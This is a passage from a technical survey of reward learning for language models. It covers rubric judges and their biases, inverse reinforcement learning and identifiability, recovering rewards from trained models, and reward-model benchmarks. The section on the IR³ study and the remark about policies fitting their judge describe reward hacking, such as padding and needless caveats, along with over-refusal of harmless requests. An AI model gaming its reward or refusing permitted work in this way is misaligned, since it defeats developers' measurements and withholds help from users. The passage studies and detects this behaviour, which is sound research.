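Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer added 8.1. Giving it a rubric based on the reference answer added 12. So rubrics help, but much of the gain comes from having a good reference answer.

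The size of the gain is also uncertain because, in the main experiments, the same small judge model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers. The policy may have learned to produce whatever that judge scores highly. The rubric method beat the plain judge score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by only 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions where a judge's biases hardly affect the results.

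Viswanathan and colleagues make a similar claim in the title of their 2025 paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for problems with a known answer and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalize spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

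### Can models write the criteria?

In the HealthBench experiment, model-written rubrics did as well as human ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a large gap between them. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. For each prompt, experts who hadn't seen the answers wrote between 2 and 10 yes-or-no criteria. Judge models then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric that the model wrote itself, or with the experts' rubric:

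| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Seven judges each scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. More computation didn't help, as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4. Increasing the number of human criteria from two to eight raised the accuracy of another judge, Gemini 3 Flash, from 75.4% to 85.3%.

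The two results are compatible because the successful rubrics in the HealthBench experiment came from a model that was given a reference answer, whereas the RubricBench models were given only the prompt. RubricBench also uses pairs chosen for difficulty, including many in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. Newer models may also have narrowed it.

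The requirements the models miss are often not stated in the prompt. One user asked for the savings on 120,000 over 30 years but didn't give an interest rate. The human rubric required asking for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that used an invented rate of 3%. Of five methods for generating rubrics, the best recovered 54% of the human criteria. With all five, more than half of the generated criteria matched no human criterion, although some of those may still have been reasonable.

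Liu, Wang and colleagues found something similar when they gave judges principles to follow. On difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles, 75.9 with principles it wrote itself, and 77.8 with principles selected because they had led to correct verdicts. A judge working alone couldn't make that selection because it wouldn't know the correct verdicts, so the last figure shows what good principles could add.

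In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute flaws in model-written rubrics to the single point of view from which a model usually writes them. Their method has the model write criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. For a request to analyze the strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ, an ordinary model-written rubric rewarded listing all the companies, while the combined rubric rewarded admitting that the task was impractical and narrowing its scope. Across three benchmarks, the method chose the better answer 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points more often than the best alternative they tested. As a training reward for a small model, it added only 1.7 points on one test and 3.4 on another.

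This also requires many judge calls. Each role writes three to seven criteria, so a rubric has 15 to 35 before exact duplicates are removed, and the judge answers a separate question about each one. For the 16 answers per prompt that Gunjal and colleagues sampled, that would be 240 to 560 calls.

### Faults of judge models and tested remedies

A judge comparing two answers may favor one because of its position. When DeepSeek built the comparisons for DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward, it asked the judge about each pair four times, with the answers in random order each time, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. Random ordering reduces the position bias but doesn't remove it. If each order is an independent coin flip, one pair in eight has the same answer first all four times. Putting each answer first twice would balance every pair.

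Length, formatting and a confident tone also sway judges. Without a rubric, two judges in the table did worse than chance on RubricBench, which suggests that these features misled them. To reduce the effect of length, DeepSeek kept the winning and losing answers in its comparisons similar in length overall. Rubrics also help, and Gunjal and colleagues found that they improved judges of every size, the smallest most.

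Judges may also prefer answers written in their own style. This was a concern in Sun and van der Schaar's experiment, where GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and then judged the results. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) guarded against stylistic cues in part of *AJ-Bench*, a benchmark for judges of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). They collected attempts at each task from several models and rewrote them in a common format. This makes a model's style harder to recognize, but they didn't measure how much style had mattered.

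A judge model may not know the answer to a hard question. Training helps with reasoning errors. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained small verifiers that beat a more capable model they had only prompted. A judge that lacks facts needs a way to look them up, as the human annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 did. Shi and colleagues gave judges search engines and access to the files, databases and programs that the agents had worked on. This raised the average F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's approvals that were right with the share of successful attempts it approved, by 0.13 to 0.72.

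Judge models can reach the wrong verdict even with a correct rubric. On RubricBench, the best judges chose the wrong answer in about 15% of pairs when they had the human criteria. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation.

### Where the weights come from

That judge gave explanation more weight than the people who wrote the rubric did. Defenders of IRL can reply that anyone who writes a rubric must also decide what counts and how much, and that the only way to check the weights is to compare the resulting rankings with what people want.

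For example, suppose raters choose between the Mars answers according to the original rewards of 2, 1 and -1. A and B differ only in padding, so avoiding padding must be worth 1. B beats C by 2 even though C gets the point for avoiding padding, so the three factual criteria must be worth 3 in total. These raters give brevity a third as much weight as the facts, while the hand-set weights gave it about a ninth (0.3 against 2.6). Inferring the weights from the raters' choices is the same kind of problem as fitting a reward model, with readable criteria as the features. PARED did something similar with eight features and expert answers.

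The choice of criteria raises the same problem. Fu and colleagues keep near-duplicate criteria from different roles because they treat agreement between roles as a sign of importance. If the educator and linguist roles both produce a criterion for brevity, worded differently, brevity counts twice. Whether it should count twice depends on what users want, which the model that wrote the criteria can only infer. DeepSeek-GRM learns from labeled preferences to write useful principles, so its readable judgments also rest on inferred preferences. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude from RubricBench that future work should teach models the priorities that people apply.

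This reply is weak for arithmetic problems, where everyone agrees on what counts as correct, but much stronger for advice, explanation and writing, where people disagree about what matters. But IRL can't always determine the weights either. In the Mars example, the three factual criteria always pass or fail together, so no number of comparisons between these answers can show how to divide the 3 points among them.

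## Can behavior show which reward lies behind it?

Suppose a language model always gives answer A, the short and correct one, to the Mars question. Rewards of 2, 1 and -1 for A, B and C explain this, because A has the highest reward. Rewards of 2, 1.99 and -1,000 explain it equally well. So does a reward of zero for every answer, because no answer then scores higher than A. Every policy is optimal under a zero reward, which is why Ng and Russell's algorithms needed an extra rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

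We can rule out a reward of zero for every output if we assume that raters choose in a noisily rational way. Such a rater would pick equally rewarded outputs equally often, so one who picks A over B 73% of the time can't have a reward of zero for both. However, more than one reward function still predicts exactly the same choices, and real people may not choose this way.

### Moving reward between tokens

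Take the answer "It is blue", and suppose that it has three tokens and ends there. If the whole reward of 2 arrives with the last token, the token rewards are 0, 0 and 2. Now give every partial answer a number, called its potential and written $\Phi$. The potential can be anything, except that a finished answer must have a potential of zero. Then change each token's reward by adding the potential of the text after the token and subtracting the potential of the text before it:

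$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The symbols are the same as before, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 in this example. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this change, known as potential shaping, in 1999 and proved that it never alters which policies are optimal. With a potential of 0 for the prompt alone, 5 after "It" and -1 after "It is", the rewards become:

| Token | Original reward | Change | New reward |
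|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0 | 5 - 0 = 5 | 5 |
| is | 0 | -1 - 5 = -6 | -6 |
| blue | 2 | 0 - (-1) = 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The total stays at 2 because each potential is added once and subtracted once. The wrong answer "It is red" shares the first two tokens. Its new token rewards of 5, -6 and 0 still add up to its original reward of -1. No comparison of finished answers could distinguish the new rewards from the original ones, even though the new ones make "It" look like an excellent start and "is" like a serious mistake.

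In text, rewards can be divided among an answer's tokens in any way that keeps the total the same, without changing the optimal behavior. Every partial answer has only one history, so a developer could pick any rewards for the earlier tokens and let the last token make up the difference. The token scores of a DPO-trained model are one such division, with changes in the value of the text as the shaping term. Every division with the same totals leads to those same scores, so they can't show which token originally earned the rater's approval.

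### A constant for every prompt

In the example, the prompt had a potential of zero. A potential of 3 would lower the first token's reward by 3, and with it the total of every answer to that prompt. The gaps between the answers wouldn't change, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only those gaps. (This constant is the term that cancels in the derivation of DPO.) A learned score can therefore be off by a different amount on every prompt and still fit the comparisons perfectly:

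| Prompt | Answer | True reward | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color of a Martian sunset | A (short, correct) | 2 | -1 |
| | B (padded, correct) | 1 | -2 |
| | C (confident, wrong) | -1 | -4 |
| Number of Martian moons | D ("Two", correct) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| | E ("Three", wrong) | -1 | 1 |

The learned score is 3 too low on the first prompt and 2 too high on the second. It ranks the answers to each prompt correctly, but across prompts it puts the wrong answer E above the correct answer A.

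A developer can still use such a score to pick the best of N answers to one prompt, or to train a policy under a KL penalty. In the formula for the best policy, the constant multiplies every answer's term by the same factor, which dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels. The developer can also compare two models by their average scores on the same prompts, since each prompt's constant appears in both averages. If raters are equally noisy on two prompts, the developer can also compare the score gap between two answers to one prompt with the gap between two answers to the other.

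The score doesn't justify concluding that a model handled the sunset question worse than the moon question. It also doesn't justify rejecting every answer below a fixed threshold, comparing models that answered different prompts, or selecting the best thousand answers from a mixed dataset. Li and colleagues did the last of these when they used a reward model to choose their 10,000 best demonstrations.

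In practice, one network scores all prompts, so similar prompts probably get similar constants. Comparing responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues proposed for a different reason, could confirm this, but comparing responses to the same prompt can't. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that if noisily rational raters compare every pair of complete trajectories, including pairs with different starting points, only one constant, shared by all prompts, remains unknown.

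### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues call a reward partially identifiable when several rewards fit the data even with unlimited data. They treat the problem as a match between evidence and use: evidence is good enough for a particular use if every reward that fits it gives the same result there. Applied to text, their theorems give the following:

| Evidence | What remains unknown about the reward |
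|---|---|
| The exact total for every answer | How the total is divided among tokens |
| Noisy comparisons of all answers, across prompts | The division, and one constant for all prompts |
| Error-free comparisons of the same answers | The division, the constant, the scale, and possibly more |
| The full policy of a noisily rational writer | The division, and a constant for each prompt |
| The full policy of an optimal writer | Everything except which choices are best |

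Raters who sometimes make mistakes provide more information than raters who never do, because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two outputs are in reward. If raters always preferred output A to B and B to C, their choices wouldn't show whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

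Skalse and colleagues also prove that if a reward can depend on the next state, a learned reward could imply almost any value in a new setting wherever the chances of the next state change. This doesn't affect single answers, because a given token always leads to the same next text. In a conversation, though, the next state includes the user's reply. Suppose an assistant asks a clarifying question, and half of its users reply helpfully while the other half get annoyed. The assistant's behavior depends only on the average reward over both replies, so a reward of 1 for either reply fits as well as 4 for a helpful reply and -2 for an annoyed one. If 90% of users in another country get annoyed, the first pair of rewards still averages 1, but the second averages -1.4.

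Combining two kinds of evidence helps if each resolves a question the other leaves open, but in a fixed environment most kinds leave similar questions open. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments instead. More varied answers can also help. In the rubric example, an answer that gives the right color but the wrong part of the sky would begin to separate the three factual criteria.

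### Telling goals from mistakes

All of these results assume that the developer knows how a person's reward produces their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. Suppose a rater always picks the padded answer B over the short answer A. There are at least four explanations:

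- The rater likes padding and chooses well.
- The rater likes short answers but mistakes length for quality.
- The rater doesn't care and always clicks on the longer answer.
- The rater hates padding and always picks the answer they like least.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behavior. They prove that any reward fits any behavior given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply produce the observed behavior. Watching the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help, since there is always a planner that covers those situations too.

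Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the reward behind a behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behavior, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior. A zero reward with a planner that just outputs the behavior is barely longer than that minimum. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds very little length, so an explanation with the opposite reward is about as simple as the original.

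A sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify every human bias. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, and the whole argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that inferring a reward requires normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. Asking raters to explain their choices doesn't avoid the problem, because an explanation is also behavior. The Bradley-Terry model makes one such assumption, that people pick the better answer more often than not. This rules out a rater who always picks the answer they like least,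 but it also rules out a much more plausible rater who likes short answers but mistakes length for quality.

This is more damaging when the necessary assumptions are more controversial. When Liu and colleagues gave annotators search engines, they assumed that a choice made after checking the facts is closer to what the annotator wants than one made before, which few people would dispute. Correcting for length is harder, because a developer has to decide how much of the preference for longer answers is a mistake.

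### A slightly wrong model of the rater

Even a developer who makes roughly the right assumptions may get the details wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly how far a person's behavior can depart from three standard models (optimal behavior, noisy rationality and maximum entropy) before those models lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

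A small change in a rater's behavior can greatly change the reward inferred from it. Suppose one answer's reward is 10 higher than another's. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model would pick the worse answer about once in 22,000 comparisons. If the rater also clicks at random 1% of the time, they would pick it in about 0.5% of comparisons. A developer who ignores the random clicks would then infer a gap of about 5.3 instead of 10.

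Random clicks preserve the order of two answers, but a small bias can reverse it when the answers are close. If one answer is better by 0.1, raters should prefer it 52.5% of the time. If the other answer's length makes it seem 0.2 better than it is, that share falls to 47.5%, and the reward model learns the wrong order. Such small differences are probably common in best-of-N, because all the candidates come from the same model.

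A wrong parameter in the model of the expert can also lead a developer to infer the wrong reward. Suppose an expert applies a discount factor of 0.999 per token and chooses between a 300-token answer with a reward of 2 and a 1,000-token answer with a reward of 3. The discounted rewards are about 1.48 and 1.10, so the expert writes the shorter answer. A developer who assumes no discounting would conclude that the shorter answer has the higher reward.

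*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats both problems in one framework. Skalse and Abate consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how people's preferences relate to their behavior. Their results concern what can go wrong and don't show how large the errors are in a typical preference dataset.

### When only a ranking is needed

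Developers who want to choose among answers can ignore most of these ambiguities. Comparing two models by their average scores is more demanding:

| Problem with the learned score | Ranking answers to one prompt | Comparing models on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward moved between tokens | Harmless | Harmless |
| A constant added for each prompt | Harmless | Harmless |
| All scores multiplied by one positive number | Harmless | Harmless |
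| Right order, wrong gaps | Harmless | Can reverse the result |
| A bias that raters share | Can reverse the result | Can reverse the result |

The gaps between rewards can change which model has the higher average, even when the order of the answers stays the same. Suppose one model writes A half the time and C half the time, while another always writes B. If the rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and -1, the first model averages 0.5 and the second averages 1. If the rewards are 2, 0 and -1, the first model still averages 0.5, but the second averages 0.

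The best-known objection to IRL is that many rewards fit the same behavior. This matters little for best-of-N if the rewards differ only in ways that don't change which output is chosen, and shared biases matter much more.

### Recovering a reward from a trained model

Researchers can train a language model on a reward they know, try to recover that reward from the model's outputs, and compare the two, which they can't do with a person because the person's true reward is unknown. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this with two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models with RL to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. To recover the reward, they used maximum-margin IRL, which looks for a reward that scores good examples higher than bad ones by a clear margin. The recovered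 reward was a linear layer on top of a frozen language model.

In the headline result, the recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, but figures in an appendix suggest lower accuracy. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind, the smaller model's reward caught only 50% of toxic sentences and correctly passed 99.2% of non-toxic ones, for an accuracy of about 75%. The larger model's reward caught 95.2% of toxic sentences and passed 74.0% of non-toxic ones, or about 85% overall.

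Joselowitz and colleagues ran training for 60 epochs (passes) and kept the reward from each one. For the 70M model, they show eight rewards that classified sentences about equally well but assigned different scores. Some gave large penalties for toxicity, while others gave large bonuses for its absence. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. But if two rewards differ only by an added constant or a scale factor, choosing between them matters little. Comparing how the eight rewards rank several answers to one prompt would show whether they disagree about which answers are better.

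They also retrained the original models on the recovered rewards and measured the probability of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that often lead to toxic text:

| Model | Before RL | RL on the original reward | RL on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the original. The result for the larger model is less informative because the original training had reduced toxicity by only 1.5 points, leaving little for the recovered reward to reproduce.

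It's doubtful how much of this is IRL. The main experiment used 1,500 training sentences from a public dataset that people had labeled as toxic or non-toxic. The non-toxic sentences served as good examples and the toxic ones as bad examples. Learning to separate two labeled groups is ordinary classification, and it would work even if nobody had trained a language model to avoid toxicity. The natural baseline is a linear classifier trained on the same labels and features.

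The comparison with the original reward supports this doubt. Both recovered rewards matched the human labels better than the original reward did, which is useful in a toxicity classifier but unexpected if they are copies of the original. On the test set, the larger model's recovered reward agreed with the original on 72% of sentences, compared with about 64% for a reward that labeled every sentence non-toxic.

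The trained model's behavior mattered in one condition, where the original RL had barely reduced toxicity. There, the recovered reward for the 70M model classified every test sentence as non-toxic, and retraining with that reward raised the probability of toxic output to 16.51%. This shows that bad examples lead to a bad reward, but a classifier trained on bad labels would fail too.

### Keeping many candidate rewards

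In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred the reward from text the models wrote. They trained language models with RL on a known toxicity classifier, then gave the original and trained versions of each model the same prompts. They paired the resulting continuations, each about 20 tokens long, and treated the trained model's text as the preferred one in each pair. They then used a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward to turn these comparisons into scores.

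The method keeps a range of possible rewards rather than settling on one. It starts with a broad probability distribution over the weights of the linear reward and narrows it over five rounds of comparisons, each starting from the distribution that the previous round produced. If the remaining rewards give a text different scores, the auditor knows not to trust the score. In a test where Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, differences among the rewards' scores separated the affected outputs from normal ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 (0.5 is chance), compared with at most 0.58 for a toxicity classifier.

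Bou and colleagues measure the width of the distribution by the log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was -196 with one round and -897 with five, which they interpret as a dramatic reduction in ambiguity. But the share of pairs in which the reward ranked the trained model's text higher stayed at about 75%.

There are two reasons to doubt that interpretation. First, exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data are used all at once or split into five rounds, so the narrowing must come from additional data or from the approximation. Second, the approximation treats the weights as independent, which can hide the kind of ambiguity in question. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights with a standard deviation of 0.14, but their difference with a standard deviation of 1.4. Each weight then has a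 standard deviation of about 0.71, but the approximation gives 0.14.

The retraining results are more convincing. A policy trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did. The additional rounds therefore improved the reward, whether or not they reduced the ambiguity. The method also ranked 77% of toxicity pairs correctly on Llama-3.1-8B and about 73% of pairs correctly on a separate helpfulness task. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward on frozen features may be too simple for complex behavior.

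### Looking for reward hacking

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover a reward to detect reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward. They train a separate network to tell the trained model's answer apart from four answers by the original model. The score that does this best is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, which DPO uses as its implicit reward, plus a constant for each prompt. The method needs only samples, so it also works when those probabilities are unavailable.

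They tested the method by training Llama-2-7B on five known reward models and then recovering each one. The rank correlation between the recovered and original rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as at least 0.89 for all five. The two rewards ranked 84 to 88% of pairs the same way. These are the best results of the three studies, but they compare the recovered reward with the one used in training instead of with human labels. If the correlations pool answers to different prompts, they also depend on constants that the method can't recover, so rank correlations within each prompt would be a cleaner measure.

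Beigi and colleagues then trained a new policy on the recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the trained model's 48.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the original model, where 50% would mean the answers were equally good. But the new policy's KL divergence from the trained model was still 0.024, about half the original model's 0.046. DPO, using the trained model's answers as the preferred ones, came slightly closer on both measures without a separate reward. A good copy of the behavior is therefore weak evidence that the method found the right reward, and Beigi and colleagues say they don't need the exact one.

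To break the reward into parts, researchers split the network's internal state into many features with a sparse autoencoder, a model that represents each state as a sum of a few recurring patterns. They then looked for features that contributed unusually much to the scores of known cases of hacking. For a model that had learned to write overly long answers, they found 22 such features, which corresponded to padding, restatement, needless caveats and general wordiness. The features' total contribution distinguished hacked answers from normal ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of hacking. Training against these features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

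However, the search needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of the hacking in question. It lets an auditor who already suspects a problem, such as a model padding its answers, find out which features are responsible, but it is much less helpful to one who doesn't know what to look for.

### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would train a large model on an unusual reward and ask a separate team to infer that reward from the model's outputs. Toxicity is a poor choice because any team would think to look for it, and existing classifiers detect it. A better reward might give 3 points for correct facts, 1 for brevity and a small bonus for mentioning a number. The team would have to report all three parts and their relative weights. The largest models in the experiments above had about 8 billion parameters, so success at that size wouldn't guarantee success with the most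 capable models.

The test should also use answers from other models, ranked within each prompt, because a reward can reproduce the trained model's behavior and still misjudge answers that model would never write. DPO's implicit reward and a plain classifier would be good baselines. The test would be even more informative if it included two models with different planted rewards that behave alike on the prompts the team can use. A sound method should report that it can't tell the two apart, then succeed when the team gets prompts on which the models differ.

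Even a perfect result would apply only to language models, whose training maximizes a reward that someone wrote down. For people, researchers could approximate the test by giving raters a scoring rule and paying them to follow it. If the raters still favored long answers, the researchers would know how much of that preference was a mistake and could check whether a reward model recovers the rule or the bias.

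## Do reward-model benchmarks predict useful rankings?

Developers who learn a reward from people can't check it against the true reward, so they usually test it on answers whose order is already clear. A benchmark might include the Mars question with A as the good answer and C as the bad one. A reward model gets that item right if it scores A higher than C.

The alternative is to train a policy on the reward model and evaluate the policy's answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as expensive and noisy, because the outcome also depends on the RL algorithm, the policy network and the amount of computation. Human approval also serves as both the training signal and the final test, so training and evaluation tend to fail in the same cases. A benchmark avoids the expense but is useful only if its scores predict how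 well a reward model works in best-of-N or training.

### What the benchmarks ask

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Random scores would reach 50%. In a best-of-four test, the good answer has to outscore three worse ones, which would happen 25% of the time with random scores. Even a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pass only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

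To test whether a benchmark predicts useful rankings, researchers score a set of reward models on it, use each model to select answers or train a policy, and calculate the correlation between the benchmark scores and the quality of those answers or policies. When there are few models, the correlation can be far from zero by chance. With 17 reward models, it would be above 0.48 or below -0.48 about one time in twenty even if benchmark scores and later quality were unrelated.

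*RewardBench* (2024) consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer each, covering chat, reasoning and safety. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, it was the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind. RM-Bench tests whether a model notices subtle changes in content and ignores differences in style, and RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios. JudgeBench tests whether a model can pick the objectively correct answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE, which has two parts. One compares a model's choices with 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other uses questions with known answers. Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right on average in any of these benchmarks, but RMB and PPE also include choices among more than two answers.

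Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, switched to one good answer and three bad ones. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are questions from real users that hadn't appeared in other benchmarks. The last column gives the scores of the best model in their table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B:

| Category | Items | What the good answer does | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 |
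| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Gets the right result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Helps or refuses as appropriate | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Stays on the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | 81.2 |

Ties tests the gaps between scores as well as their order, while the other categories test only the order. For example, one question asks for a color of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct color above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

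### Scores of the leading models

Explicit reward models that output a single number, often called scalar models, still lead most published tables. In the table below, the RewardBench 2 figures come from Malik and colleagues and include models from mid-2025. The last row comes from *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. The rest come from *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), published at the end of September. That paper's table includes only one Skywork-Reward-V2 model and three judge models, so higher scores may exist.

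| Benchmark | Top scalar model listed | Top judge model listed |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | 82.1 (LMUnit, 72B) |
| RM-Bench | 82.6 | 74.5 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| RMB, pairs | 81.2 | 73.8 (GPT-4o) |
| PPE, correctness | 75.1 | 69.2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| JudgeBench | 73.4 | 64.8 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| LegalRewardBench | 78.1 | 86.9 (Claude Opus 4.7) |

All six scalar scores belong to models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The judge models in the middle four rows date from 2024, so those rows don't show that scalar models are still ahead. On the legal questions, GPT-4o scored 74.6, below the best scalar model, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored well above that model. Newer judges may have overtaken scalar models elsewhere too. But law may be a special case, since Huang, Zhou and colleagues suspect that a lack of good legal preference data holds scalar models back.

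Implicit rewards do worse than explicit reward models. On *RMGAP*, the better of the two DPO-trained models picked the right answer from four options 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.3% for an explicit reward model with the same backbone.

Small score differences between models are weak evidence that one is better. Sampling error on RewardBench 2 is about one point for a model near the top, so the two-point lead in the first row could be due to chance. Scores for the same model can differ even more between reports. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists a RewardBench 2 score of 74.5 for the Skywork model that Malik and colleagues put at 84.1.

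A high score on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of the score on another. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, from the earlier Skywork series, scored 93.8 on RewardBench, 67.3 on RM-Bench and 60.2 on RMB. Frick and colleagues measured its accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs at 56%, barely above chance.

### Predicting best-of-N and training

Malik and colleagues used the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answers. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. The benchmark's mathematics category was an especially good predictor of results in mathematics and coding, while the Focus and Ties categories were weaker predictors.

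This is strong evidence that the benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones for best-of-N, but weaker evidence that it can rank the good ones, which a developer choosing from the top of a leaderboard needs it to do. If the relationship stayed the same but the scores had only a third of the spread, the correlation would fall to about 0.5.

RewardBench 2 scores were much less informative when Malik and colleagues used reward models for training. They trained the same language model with PPO on 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. The model started at 54.1, and DPO on comparable preference data gave 60.3. PPO reached about the same level with every decent reward model from the same lineage, although these reward models scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2. So the benchmark could roughly identify the worst reward models but couldn't rank the others.

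The benchmark also failed to predict a bad match between reward model and policy. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve a policy that started from Tulu 3 SFT, another fine-tuned version of the same base model, even when they were among the top scorers. Performance also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model. They found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N performance well and training performance poorly.

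For a more realistic measure of success, Frick and colleagues trained a language model with different reward models and put the results on Chatbot Arena, where people voted on answers without knowing which model wrote them. Among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training. They point out that benchmarks often create a bad answer by damaging a good one or changing the prompt, which produces errors unlike those a policy makes on its own. For PPE's correctness test, they instead sampled 32 answers to each question from one model and paired right answers with wrong ones. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also examined whether accuracy predicts later performance.

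Wang and colleagues provide a small recent test. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on three reward models, including their own DRM, which predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. MT-Bench measures the quality of the trained model's conversations:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Average of six scores | MT-Bench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 62.9 | 64.3 | 73.6 |
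| DRM | 65.6 | 66.2 | 74.8 |

Of the three reward models, ArmoRM has the highest score on RewardBench 2 but produced the worst policy, so a developer using only that benchmark would have chosen the wrong model. RMB, JudgeBench and the average over all six columns of the table each rank the models in the same order as the policies they produced. Three models are too few to establish which benchmark is best, since a random order would be right one time in six.

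### Accurate scores that barely differ

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* offers one explanation for the gap between accuracy and training results. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of training depends on how much the scores vary across the answers that the policy writes. In a simple form of RL, each step changes the logit of answer $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y \mid x)\left(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)\right)$$

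where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. If every answer has nearly the same score, these terms are all close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

Two invented reward models score the three Mars answers. The flat model ranks them correctly but gives them almost equal scores. The spread model wrongly scores the padded answer above the short one, but it gives the false answer a much lower score than either.

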